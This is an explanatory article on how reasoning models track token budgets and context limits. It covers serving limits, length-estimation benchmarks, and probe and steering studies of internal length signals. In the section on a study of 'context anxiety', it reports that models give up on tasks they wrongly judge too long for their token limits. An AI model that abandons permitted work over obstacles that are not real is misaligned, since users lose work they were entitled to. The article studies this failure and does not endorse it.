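# Token-budget and context-length awareness in reasoning models

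## What limits does a reasoning model run under?

Token-budget awareness is a language model's ability to report and act on the limits on how much text it may read and write, and on how much it is using. Context-length awareness is the same ability applied to one of those limits, the amount of text the model can process at once. Both matter most for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought that may be far longer than the answer that follows. Here, a model "knows" a limit if it can state the figure correctly or fit its output to it, whether or not it has any experience of the limit.

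### Tokens, and why reasoning takes so many

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often part of a word. It writes them one at a time. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the sequence so far, p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer text, so an answer of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 rounds. The loop ends when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the response, or when the software stops running the network before then.

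Each round passes through the same fixed stack of layers, whether the problem is hard or easy. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation on a harder problem, because later rounds can read what earlier rounds wrote. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, argues that a model answering in a single pass has no scratch work, no checking and no chance to change approach halfway. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason in steps. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, with a further reward for the right format, but no reward for the chain of thought itself. R1 still learned to write intermediate explanations, backtrack and correct itself.

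The extra reasoning text is expensive. According to OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer paid for all 1,186 but saw only 162. More reasoning often improves accuracy, but with diminishing returns, and Anthropic warns that the highest setting on its Claude Opus 4.7 model can lead to overthinking on some tasks.

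Long texts are also harder for the network to process. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the usual architecture, the transformer, lets every token attend to every other, which gives n² pairwise relationships for n tokens, so doubling the text quadruples the pairs. It also reports that a model recalls what is in its context less accurately as the context grows, an effect practitioners call context rot. It describes this decline as gradual, whereas some of the limits below take effect abruptly.

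### Five limits

In the table, the maker is the company that offers the model, and the customer is whoever writes the software that calls it.

| Limit | Who sets it | What enforces it | Whether the model sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The maker | The serving software | Usually not |
| Output cap | The customer, up to the maker's maximum | The serving software | Not unless someone writes it into the prompt |
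| Reasoning budget | The customer | Nothing strict: the model aims at it | Yes, through the prompt |
| Effort setting | The customer, or the maker's default | Nothing strict: the model's training gives it effect | Yes, through the prompt |
| Budget for a whole agent task | The customer | Nothing strict if advisory, the harness if hard | Yes if advisory, not necessarily if hard |

The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, it holds one million tokens on the company's current models and 200,000 on older ones. Everything in a request counts toward this limit, including the system prompt, all earlier messages, documents, images, tool definitions, tool results, and the new output with its reasoning. On some older Claude models, the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns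 before the next turn begins. This frees space, but the context then no longer holds a full record of the tokens the model has used. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive running updates on how much space is left.

An output cap is an enforced maximum on the tokens generated in one request. Claude models with a million-token window can write at most 128,000 tokens per request, and the customer can set any lower cap. Reasoning counts toward the cap, so a run can end before the answer starts. OpenAI warns customers that they may pay for input and reasoning but receive no visible text, and suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. If the customer doesn't set a cap, a default may apply. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, lists a default of 2,000 tokens, well below what a reasoning model may need for one hard problem.

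A reasoning budget applies only to the chain of thought. On the Claude models that accept one, the customer sets a budget of at least 1,024 tokens, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes as a target that the model may fall well short of. The budget is part of the prompt the model receives, as a demonstration of prompt caching shows. Anthropic stores the processed beginning of a prompt so that a later request with the same beginning costs less. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a second request with an unchanged budget reused 1,370 stored tokens. A third request raised the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and reused none of them, because the new budget changed the prompt.

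Model makers have been moving away from numeric token budgets. Claude models from the 4.7 generation on reject a reasoning budget and instead take an effort setting, which coarsely controls how much the model reasons. A comparison of providers by the software company Docker shows the same change at Google, where Gemini 2.5 took a token count and Gemini 3 takes a level from minimal to high. Claude's levels run from low to max, and Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects answers and tool calls as well as reasoning. No level stands for a fixed quantity, and the same level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Claude Sonnet 5. A model given "medium" therefore has guidance on how thorough to be but no token count to track.

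The last limit applies to work that runs over many requests. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop, and the harness, the software around the model, calls it again after each tool result. An output cap applies to each call separately, so it does little to limit the total. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget for the whole loop, which the model sees as a countdown and can exceed. The budget counts each token once, even though the harness resends the full history with every request. In Anthropic's example, an agent auditing a code repository makes three requests, uses 5,000, then 6,800, then 7,200 tokens, and has 81,000 left of 100,000. A harness can also impose a hard ceiling, which works whether or not the model is told about it. Docker's agent software, for example, limits the money or working time spent on a session, including any sub-tasks the agent delegates.

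Developers' documentation is good evidence of which limits their software enforces, but weaker evidence of how closely a model follows a limit that is only advisory.

### Which limit stops a run

Several limits apply at once, and the tightest one ends the run. If W is the size of the window, n the number of tokens already in it and C the output cap, a request can generate at most

min(W − n, C)

tokens. Take a window of 200,000 tokens with 150,000 already in it, and a cap of 64,000, the maximum output of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons*. The window has room for 50,000 more, so generation stops there with 14,000 tokens of the cap unspent. If the customer lowers the cap to 32,000, the cap stops the run and 18,000 tokens of the window stay empty.

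Systems handle these limits differently. Claude models from the 4.5 generation on accept the first of these requests, although 150,000 and 64,000 add up to more than the window. If the output then fills the window, the software returns a code for that, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a different code for reaching the cap. Earlier Claude models reject the request before generating anything, unless the customer opts in to the newer behaviour. All Claude models reject an input that is too long by itself. OpenAI returns the same reason, "max_output_tokens", for both kinds of stop, so the customer cannot tell from that label alone which limit the run hit.

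When a conversation would fill the context window, compaction can replace the earlier part with a summary so that the model can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that the customer can request the summary or set a threshold at which the software produces it. OpenAI also offers the threshold option. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. The summary may omit a detail that turns out to matter later.

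Compaction frees space in the context window, but it does not change the output cap the customer set or reset a task budget. If a 5,000-token summary replaces the 150,000 tokens in the example, the window has room for 195,000 more. Anthropic's software still counts the tokens the agent used on the task before the summary, so the agent can have a nearly empty window and almost no budget left.

### What reaches the model

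In the basic design, a model has no access to its token cap or to the count of tokens it has generated. The network receives a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. The customer's request sets the cap, and the serving software keeps the count. When the count reaches the cap, the software stops calling the network and sends a stop code to the customer.

In the example, the network receives the same 150,000 tokens whether the cap is 32,000 or 64,000. If sampling then produces the same tokens, the network's internal states are identical in both runs until the software ends the shorter one, so neither the model nor a researcher could determine from those states which cap was in force. The network receives information about the order of its tokens and may carry some trace of how far along it is, but not of how many tokens remain. At token 180,000, a model could be 20,000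 tokens from the end of a 200,000-token window or 820,000 tokens from the end of a 1,000,000-token window.

A model can learn about its token limits and how many tokens it has used in three ways. First, someone can put the figures in its context. Second, it can learn typical values in training. If a training run cuts off long responses and gives no reward for a response without an answer, it pushes the model to finish within the usual length, whether or not the model could state that length. Third, the model can infer something from its internal states, such as how much it has written or how close it is to a solution. The limits it learned in training may be very different from those in deployment. For example, a model trained with room for 30,000 tokens of reasoning gets no warning when a host's default allows only 2,000.

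These routes lead to different quantities. The remaining allowance is the number of tokens a model may still use before it reaches a limit. The cost to go is the number it will still use to finish. If a limit would cut the model off, the cost to go is the number it would have used without that limit.

Suppose the model in the example is rewriting a program and receives an accurate notice that 50,000 tokens remain. It expects to need 20,000 to finish the job, but would actually need 70,000. The model knows its remaining allowance but underestimates how many tokens it needs, so the context window runs out 20,000 tokens before the program is finished. A model can also estimate its needs correctly but not know its allowance. If the job does need 20,000 tokens, but the customer has set a cap of 10,000 that the model doesn't know about, the program still ends half finished.

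A counter can calculate how many tokens remain in a budget without understanding the task. Estimating how many more tokens the model will use to finish requires a forecast of its own behaviour. That number depends on the difficulty of the task, the model's habits and chance, because the same prompt can produce a short chain of thought on one run and a long one on the next. Showing the model its remaining budget can also change the number, since Anthropic states that its models' thinking scales down as a task budget depletes. A model that finishes on time when shown a countdown therefore hasn't necessarily forecast how many tokens it would use.

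The number of tokens left and the number a task will take are both facts about the system producing the text, so a model that gets them right knows something about its own situation. Does that amount to knowing how its own machinery works, or lead to it? The model's knowledge could stop at the numbers. It could also be part of a causal model, or help to build one. A causal model represents what produces what, and the system could use it to work out what would happen if someone doubled the token cap, compacted the context or moved the system to different hardware.

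## Can a model tell how long its own output is?

A model given a token cap cannot work out how many tokens it has left unless it also has a count of the tokens it has used. Researchers can test whether a model can produce this count by showing it text it has already written and asking how long the text is. The text is finished, so the model does not have to predict how much more it will write. Researchers can then compare its answer with the exact count from a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

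### Estimates of finished text

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, ran this test on three small open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote a total of 1,000 summaries of US government reports from the GovReport dataset, each with a target length picked at random between 100 and 400 tokens. The researchers then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens the text contained.

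The study measured two errors. The estimation error is the gap between the model's estimate and the true length, and the control error is the gap between the true length and the target. If a model is asked for 300 tokens, writes 260 and then estimates that it wrote 200, its estimation error is 60 tokens and its control error is 40.

The estimation error grew with the length of the summary in all three models, whether length was measured in tokens, words or sentences. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models get worse at tracking length as texts get longer. That is hard to judge because they report the error as a number of tokens rather than as a percentage of the summary's length. A model that always guessed 20% too low would be off by 20 tokens on a 100-token summary and by 80 on a 400-token one, without being any worse at the longer text.

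Of the two Qwen3 models, the one that estimated length better also controlled it better. Two models are weak evidence of a correlation, but Llama allows a comparison within a single model. It estimated words much better than tokens, and it also followed word targets much better. On GovReport, it missed word targets by 33 words on average and token targets by 109 tokens. Tokens are somewhat shorter than words, but not by nearly enough to explain that difference.

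A larger benchmark, *LIFEBench*, supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 26 models targets from 16 to 8,192 words and found that a core bottleneck was the models' failure to recognise how much they had written. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was the best at hitting exact targets, but it still missed by an average of 8% at 1,024 words, 16% at 4,096 and 66% at 8,192. These results are only indirect evidence about counting, because some models stopped early or falsely claimed that they could not write so much, and a model could do either even if it counted perfectly.

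### Exact counts and newer models

The *TASE* benchmark (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test in English, Chinese and Korean. Its "tokens" are English words or Chinese and Korean characters, not the units that a tokenizer produces. In one half of the length task, a model counts the words or characters in a sequence of 5 to 254, and an answer that is off by one scores nothing. The English sequences are consecutive entries from a word list, so their meaning doesn't help. In the other half, the model writes a text on a given topic with an exact number of words or characters.

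The models' average accuracy at counting was above 60% for sequences under 10 words and below 20% for those over 75. Their accuracy at writing to an exact length fell from over 60% to under 10% across the same range. OpenAI's o3 was the exception, staying between 80% and 100% at every length on both tasks. It scored 93.7% overall on the length task, compared with 98.2% for human volunteers, 52.2% for DeepSeek-R1, 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20.3% for GPT-4.1.

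Zhao and colleagues infer that o3's architecture or training has overcome the problem, but they did not test how. o3 may number the words one by one in its chain of thought. Prompting o1-mini to think step by step raised its average on the benchmark's five token-awareness tasks from 23.2% to 37.5%. But DeepSeek-R1 also writes out long reasoning and got only about half the length questions right. Counting this way would be of little use to a model with a tight budget, because numbering every item in a 5,000-token text would take at least another 5,000 tokens.

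A model that fails at an exact count can still have some sense of length. In another task from the same benchmark, models ranked three sequences that differed in length by about 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 77.3% right, compared with about 17% for guessing. Training also helps. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with a reward that shrank in proportion to the length error, alongside rewards for the other tasks, and its score on the length task rose from 4.9% to 27.2%.

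More recent models still misjudge their own token use. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 Thinking and o4 Mini, on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the solutions quickly get long. After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens it had needed and divided its estimate by the true number.

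Igbinedion and colleagues sorted the attempts by whether the model showed "context anxiety", meaning that its reasoning included a statement that the task was too much for its token limits. Estimates averaged about 24% too high in attempts with such a statement and 19% too low in attempts without one. High and low guesses partly cancel in these averages, so the typical error on a single attempt may be larger. The researchers suggest that overestimating how many tokens a task needs leads models to give up on it. But they collected the estimates after the attempts, so a model might equally have given a high figure because it had just described the task as too long.

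None of these tests included a model released in 2026, and o3's results show how much models from the same period can differ. The figures are therefore weak evidence about current models.

### Why counting is hard for a transformer

The serving software keeps the running count of tokens. The network has no built-in counter, so it must compute any count from its input sequence.

Attention, the network's main way of combining information across a text, is poorly suited to measuring length. An attention step gives each earlier token a weight, and a function called softmax scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The result is a weighted average, which doesn't preserve totals. If half the tokens in a text are the letter "a", an attention step that weights all tokens equally returns one half, whether the text has 10 tokens or 1,000.

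*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that a transformer cannot count the tokens in a sequence if it has neither positional encodings, which carry information about order, nor causal masking, which stops a token from attending to later ones. Language models normally have causal masking and some information about position, so the proof identifies a difficulty but does not show that they cannot count.

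*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies the related task of counting how often a particular token occurs in a text of length n. If the network represents each token with at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens in the vocabulary, every token can have its own direction. A single attention step can then tally the whole text, and the next layer can read off the count.

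If m is larger than d, the directions overlap and the tallies interfere. Once m is at least 2d, the error on some texts is at least on the order of √n. The network can instead attend only to copies of the token it is counting. With k copies, each gets a weight of 1/k, and the network must then compute k from 1/k. Yehudai and colleagues prove that the layer doing this must widen in proportion to n, so a network of fixed size cannot count accurately this way on arbitrarily long texts. They also tested Google's Gemini and Gemma models, which counted well in texts made of two symbols but did worse as the vocabulary grew.

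Overlapping directions should matter less for measuring total length than for counting how often one token occurs, since every token adds one to the length whatever it is. The inversion problem plausibly still applies, because attention spread evenly over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n.

Position information alone is not enough for a model to report a text's length. Many models use relative encodings, which give the distance between two tokens but not either token's absolute position. Even with absolute positions, the model has to compute the length. If a summary runs from position 40 to position 339 of a prompt, the network must find both ends, calculate that the summary is 300 tokens long, and write that number in digits.

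Tokenization adds another obstacle, because the network receives each token as a single identifying number, without the letters inside it. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) found that GPT-4o mini's counting accuracy depended on how the text was divided into tokens, even when the model reasoned step by step. Tokenization explains errors in counting letters and words better than errors in counting tokens, which are the units the network receives. Yet Llama estimated words better than tokens. One guess is that its training text often stated word counts and rarely token counts.

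A network can nevertheless learn to count internally when its training makes a count useful. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The paper found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and compares the total with the width of earlier lines to estimate how many characters are left. The model starts a new line if the next word will not fit.

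The researchers trained probes, small predictors that read a quantity from a model's internal states, to recover this character count. The probes were accurate to within about 5 characters on lines of up to 150. The researchers also replaced the internal signal for one count with the signal for another, which changed where the model broke the line. This second result is stronger evidence because it shows that the model uses the count as well as representing it.

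The count covers one line, and the model uses it to place line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues did not examine whether the model could state it. A model's internal states may therefore hold more information about length than its answers do, and *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that probes can also estimate how much output remains. The proofs about attention and the experiments on line breaks are solid for the tasks they cover. However, Xiao and colleagues measured their models' errors without tracing them to a mechanism, so any explanation of those errors remains conjecture.

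### Supplying the count from outside

Xiao and colleagues then gave the models the number they had failed to estimate. The prompt states a target length and explains that a tool can report how much the model has written. Generation then goes as follows:

1. The model writes until it reaches the end of a sentence.
2. The software detects the end of the sentence and pauses generation.
3. An outside counter runs the model's own tokenizer on the output so far.
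4. The software adds a short tag with the number of tokens used.
5. The model continues writing, with the tag now part of its context.

For targets in words or sentences, the software uses a different counter. The pauses come at the ends of sentences so that the tags do not interrupt a thought. An earlier method, Markergen, inserts its counts within sentences and needs several passes. In the researchers' own reimplementation, Markergen used about five times as many tokens, and another model acting as judge rated its summaries lower.

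The table shows the average miss in tokens and the share of texts within 10 tokens of the target. The second task is writing short biographies.

| Task and model | Average miss, no feedback | Average miss, feedback | Within 10 tokens, no feedback | Within 10 tokens, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport, Qwen3-4B | 58.19 | 61.30 | 11.94% | 21.35% |
| GovReport, Qwen3-8B | 52.04 | 22.81 | 15.20% | 58.24% |
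| GovReport, Llama-3.1-8B | 108.65 | 33.88 | 5.93% | 41.30% |
| Biographies, Qwen3-4B | 80.46 | 93.36 | 8.24% | 35.68% |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 78.85 | 22.78 | 8.74% | 66.01% |
| Biographies, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.64 | 36.90 | 6.98% | 39.04% |

Feedback cut the average length error by more than half for the two larger models. On GovReport, the judge's rating for Qwen3-8B fell only from 4.96 to 4.84 out of 5. The drop in error is better evidence than the earlier correlation because the researchers changed what the model was told about its length and its length control improved.

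Qwen3-4B's average miss grew on both tasks, although Xiao and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. More of its texts landed close to the target, so the rest must have missed by more. On the biographies, the texts outside the 10-token margin missed by about 87 tokens on average without feedback and by at least 139 with it. On ELI5, a set of general questions that call for long answers, the larger Qwen3-8B's average miss also grew, from 59.84 to 60.99 tokens, and the rated quality of its answers dropped from 7.83 to 6.78 out of 10.

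A single worked example in the prompt largely fixed this. With both an example and feedback, Qwen3-4B's average miss fell to 26.33 tokens on GovReport and 14.49 on the biographies, and Qwen3-8B's fell to 10.33 on ELI5 with no loss of quality. Apparently the models had to be shown how to use the number as well as given it.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on their own answers, after changing each stated target to roughly match the answer's length. On ELI5, this training alone reduced Qwen3-8B's average miss to 23.72 tokens, and training with feedback reduced it to 16.41. With the tags, training reached a similar level of control in at most a quarter as many steps. BudgetThinker, a training method for reasoning models, also relies on inserted signals about length.

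These models are better at using a supplied token count than at producing one, at least for texts of a few hundred tokens. The tag gives only the number of tokens already used, so the model still has to subtract that from the target to find how many remain. Summaries are also an easy case because they can stop after almost any sentence, while a proof or program has to continue until it is complete, however many tokens that takes.

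## Is the length still to come encoded inside the model?

A counter outside the model cannot measure how many tokens are still to come, because the model has not written them yet. Before the response ends, that number can exist only as a forecast in the model's internal states. A token cap that the model has not been told about does not affect those states, so any length signal in them reflects how much the model tends to write rather than how much it is allowed to write.

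### What a linear probe can show

For every token in its context, a transformer computes a hidden state at each layer, a list of numbers that later layers build on. To train a probe for the number of tokens remaining, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the hidden states and pairs each one with the true value. A linear probe then learns one weight for each number in the state, and its estimate is the weighted sum

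r̂ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The model itself does not change, and the researcher measures the probe's error on responses it did not learn from.

The probe is linear because a large network trained on hidden states might work out the length itself from scattered clues, so its success would be weak evidence that the model encodes length. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, but that sum can still combine clues. If the hidden state encodes that a question looks like an exam problem, and exam problems usually get long answers, the probe will predict length fairly well even if nothing in the model represents length. And if the model does hold an estimate of length, finding it does not show that the model uses it when choosing the next token.

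### Forecasting the tokens that remain

*How Much is Left?* contains the most detailed tests. For a response of T tokens, the quantity to predict at position t is

r_t = T − t.

T includes the special token that ends the response, so the target is zero when the model stops. The researchers trained two linear probes. The Completion Length Probe predicts T from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The Remaining Count Probe estimates r_t at every position in the response.

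Two simpler methods serve as baselines for the Remaining Count Probe. The first predicts the dataset median at every position, so beating it shows that the hidden states carry some information about the remaining length. The second takes the Completion Length Probe's forecast from the start of the response and subtracts one for each token written, so beating it shows that the states during the response add information beyond that initial forecast.

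The paper illustrates this with an invented four-token answer to the question "How old is the son?"

| Token | True number remaining | Constant | Countdown | Remaining Count Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Average error | | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The countdown falls at the right rate, but it starts five tokens too high and stays that way. The probe's estimate rises from 3 to 4 at the third token while the true number falls, because the probe makes a fresh estimate at each position. The probe still has by far the smallest error.

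The real experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama's answers averaged about 230 tokens. The constant's predictions of the remaining length were off by 70.15 tokens on average, the countdown's by 44.04 and the Remaining Count Probe's by 36.59. More than three quarters of the probe's improvement over the constant was therefore available before Llama began its answer.

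The Remaining Count Probe beat the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset tested. It beat the countdown by more than a token in 13, lost to it by more than a token in five, and came within a token of it in the other two. Two of the five losses were on OpenThoughts, a set of long reasoning problems and the dataset closest to what reasoning models do. There, Llama's and Olmo's hidden states during the response added nothing useful to the forecast from the prompt, though Mistral's did.

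These figures cover only responses that ended on their own within 1,024 tokens, because the true length of an unfinished response is unknown. On OpenThoughts, this rule excluded 31% of Llama's test responses. The results therefore don't show whether a model's states would reveal that it was about to overrun a budget.

Several controls help explain where the accuracy comes from. In one, the researchers predicted the length of Llama's GSM8K answers from the prompt's length and vocabulary, without using the model. The average error was 50.5 tokens, compared with 58.7 for a constant prediction and 42.3 for the Completion Length Probe. These surface features thus account for about half of the probe's improvement over the constant prediction. A method that also used word order might account for more.

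In another control, the researchers trained probes on shuffled targets, so that each hidden state was paired with the wrong remaining length. These probes missed by about 67 tokens, against 34.5 for a normal probe trained in the same run. One version shuffled the targets only within each response, which let the probe learn a response's average remaining length but not how that length fell from token to token. This probe did hardly better than the constant prediction, so most of the normal probe's advantage comes from tracking how far through the response the model is.

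Chance also limits how accurately any method can predict an answer's length from the prompt. Llama wrote ten answers to each problem, and each answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. The Completion Length Probe's error was only about a fifth larger, at 42.3 tokens.

The signal takes some processing to produce. In Qwen3-4B, probe errors were large in the early layers, fell through the middle third of the network, and then levelled off. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to follow length instructions, reports a similar pattern. At the first token of a response, probes could not predict its length from shallow layers but began to succeed around layer 10. At the last token, when the text was complete, shallow layers were enough. Models therefore seem to measure existing text and forecast future text at different stages of processing. However, some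 of the first-token signal may simply be the length requested in the prompt.

### Moving a probe to another task

A probe can do well on one dataset by learning how long that dataset's answers usually are. To check for this, the researchers trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. A probe passed if it predicted length more accurately than always guessing the test dataset's median, a demanding standard because the probe had never seen that dataset.

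Probes trained on natural-language tasks passed in 29 of 44 cases. In two other datasets, both synthetic, the model had to count up or down to a number no larger than 300. Probes trained on these passed in only 2 of 28 cases, both times when a probe trained on counting up was tested on counting down. Probes trained on counting passed in none of the 22 cases where they were tested on natural language, while probes trained on natural language passed in 10 of the 18 cases where they were tested on counting.

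In the counting tasks, a single number in the prompt fixes the length of the response, so a probe can do well by finding any trace of that number. The researchers suggest that with natural language, a probe has to find something that holds across many kinds of question. That is plausible, and the 29 successes are good evidence that the probes learned more than the typical response length in a single dataset.

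The 15 failures show that the signal is far from universal. On Llama, a probe trained on OpenThoughts missed by 107.94 tokens on GSM8K, while always guessing the median missed by 70.15. Probes transferred least successfully to GSM8K, working in 2 of 6 attempts. Such failures should not occur if a model keeps one accurate internal count of its remaining tokens, because a probe that learned to read the count on one task could read it on any other.

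### The jump at "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they start to question an earlier step, and the word usually means more text is coming. In one Qwen3-4B response that the researchers chose as an illustration, the probe's estimate of the remaining tokens rose from 71 to 277 at this word. The estimate moved in the right direction, but 802 tokens actually remained.

The researchers then examined all 55 occurrences of "Wait" in 1,287 of Qwen3-4B's GSM8K answers. The estimate rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at these words, but fell by an average of 0.7 at comparable positions in other answers. It rose at 95% of the "Wait" tokens and 48% of the comparison tokens. No other token raised the estimate as much on average.

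The probe may simply be responding to the word "Wait", as the researchers acknowledge. In the answers it learned from, "Wait" tended to come before long continuations, so a large positive weight on any trace of that word would produce the same jump. Researchers could check this by comparing cases where "Wait" leads to a long correction with cases where it leads to a short one. If the estimate rose by the same amount in both, the probe would be reacting to the word rather than to how much work remained. The original test also covers only one model and dataset, and 53 of the 55 events came from the quarter of answers on which the probe was least accurate.

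Another kind of predictor shows the same association with particular words. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a separate language model, LenVM, to estimate how much another model will still write. For a response of L tokens, its target at position t is

G_t = −(1 − γ^(L−t)),

where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ were 0.999, the target would be about −0.10 with 100 tokens left and −0.63 with 1,000 left. This squeezes responses of very different lengths into the range from −1 to 0. Words such as "wait", "think" and "try" moved LenVM's estimate towards a longer response, while "therefore" and "clearly" moved it towards a shorter one. LenVM learned these associations from the lengths of finished responses, so a predictor can pick them up whether or not the model writing the text has any forecast of its own.

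### Progress through a reasoning trace

Most answers in these tests are a few hundred tokens long, while a reasoning model may write tens of thousands. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, studied three small reasoning models: DeepScaleR-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. They collected reasoning traces for about 25,000 maths problems and trained linear probes to predict how far through the trace each token was, in ten bands from 0–10% to 91–100%.

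Progress is not the same as the cost to go, but one gives the other if the number of tokens already written is known. After k tokens at a progress of p, the number remaining is

k(1 − p)/p.

Early in a trace, a small error in a probe's estimate of progress becomes a large error in the estimated number of tokens left. For example, a model that has written 3,000 tokens and is 30% of the way through has 7,000 left, but if a probe estimated its progress at 40%, the implied number would be 4,500.

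The best probe predicted the right band 35.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B, compared with 10% for random guessing, and its predictions were off by about one band on average. The best results for the other two models were close to 30%. But the probes were trained only on traces of up to 16,000 tokens, and on longer ones accuracy fell to 21.2% for Qwen3-4B and about 13% for DeepScaleR.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that these results may partly reflect each token's position in the trace. If every trace were about 8,000 tokens long, token 4,000 would always be the halfway point, and a probe could score perfectly from position alone. The drop on longer traces fits this explanation. No training trace exceeded 16,000 tokens, so token 8,000 was always at least halfway through. In a 20,000-token trace it is only 40% of the way through, so a probe that relied on position would overestimate how far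 along it is.

### Changing the length from inside

If a model uses its internal length signal, changing the signal should change the length. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a state along this direction raises or lowers the probe's estimate. *How Much is Left?* applied this kind of steering to Llama on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. At one layer, the researchers replaced each hidden state h with

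h + αw/‖w‖,

where w is the probe's direction at that layer and α is the strength of the push. The table shows the results at layer 24.

| α | Average length in tokens | Answers that reached the 1,024-token cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 110.6 | 0.0% |
| −8 | 155.3 | 0.0% |
| −4 | 212.7 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 227.1 | 0.5% |
| +4 | 240.0 | 0.7% |
| +8 | 282.9 | 2.1% |
| +12 | 741.2 | 58.0% |

At layer 24, answer length changed smoothly in the expected direction between −8 and +8, and the unsteered model still assigned the text fairly high probability. At +12, more than half the answers ran to the cutoff. Results at the other two layers were erratic. Steering by +4 made answers shorter instead of longer at layer 8, and at layer 16 it made 67% of answers run to the cutoff. The researchers chose layer 24 and the ±8 range after seeing all these results, so the smooth pattern may not hold elsewhere. They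 also didn't measure whether the steered answers were still correct.

A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison with random directions. Disturbing a network's hidden states in almost any way can damage its output, and damaged output may be shorter or longer than usual. At layer 8, a push of −8 cut the average answer to 22 tokens, but the text was so improbable that the model had evidently stopped answering normally. The opposite effects of positive and negative pushes at layer 24 suggest that the direction matters. They show that it can control length, but not that the model uses it when nobody interferes.

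Other researchers have steered the length of reasoning without a length probe. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) built a steering vector from one long and one short chain of thought for the same problem. Adding or subtracting it lengthened or shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K while maintaining accuracy. Controlling Thinking Speed, a 2025 method described in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), derives its vector from differences between fast and slow reasoning. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) instead contrasts the model's states just before another reasoning step with those just before the final answer.

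None of these directions comes from a count of tokens. They may shorten the output by making the model write more tersely, check its work less or move to the answer sooner. A direction can therefore control length without representing it, which weakens the case for reading the probe's direction as an internal count.

LenVM controls length without changing the model's hidden states. At each step, the software considers several likely next tokens, uses LenVM to estimate how much text would follow each one, and favours those expected to lead to a shorter response. With this method, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 63% of GSM8K problems using roughly 200 tokens on average, compared with about 6% when the software cut answers off to reach the same average. The model could already produce the shorter solutions, but it needed an outside estimate of length to select them.

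### A model that settles its length first

In all of these models, a forecast of length would have to be implicit, because the model produces only the next token. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma instead fills a block of many positions with random tokens and then revises the whole block in a series of steps. Positions after the end of the response hold a padding token, so the model's output includes a prediction of where the response will end.

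Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, asked for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis. After a single step, the model was almost certain that every position beyond 55 would be padding, although it had not settled on the words. The final response was 50 tokens long. If pᵢ is the probability that position i holds padding, the expected length is

E[L] = Σ (1 − pᵢ).

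With five positions and padding probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, the expected length is 2.5 tokens. Engels and colleagues changed the number of sentences in the request and found that this estimate closely tracked the final length after one step and was almost exact by the third.

The forecast can be read without a probe because it is part of the text the model is composing. Fixing the length early also affects the content. In another example, the model first expected a two-digit answer, and when it changed to a single digit, it had to shift all the following tokens back by one position. However, the evidence on length is thin because it comes from variations on one prompt, and a request for a set number of sentences already gives the model a good idea of how long the response should be.

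### The gap between the signal and the stated forecast

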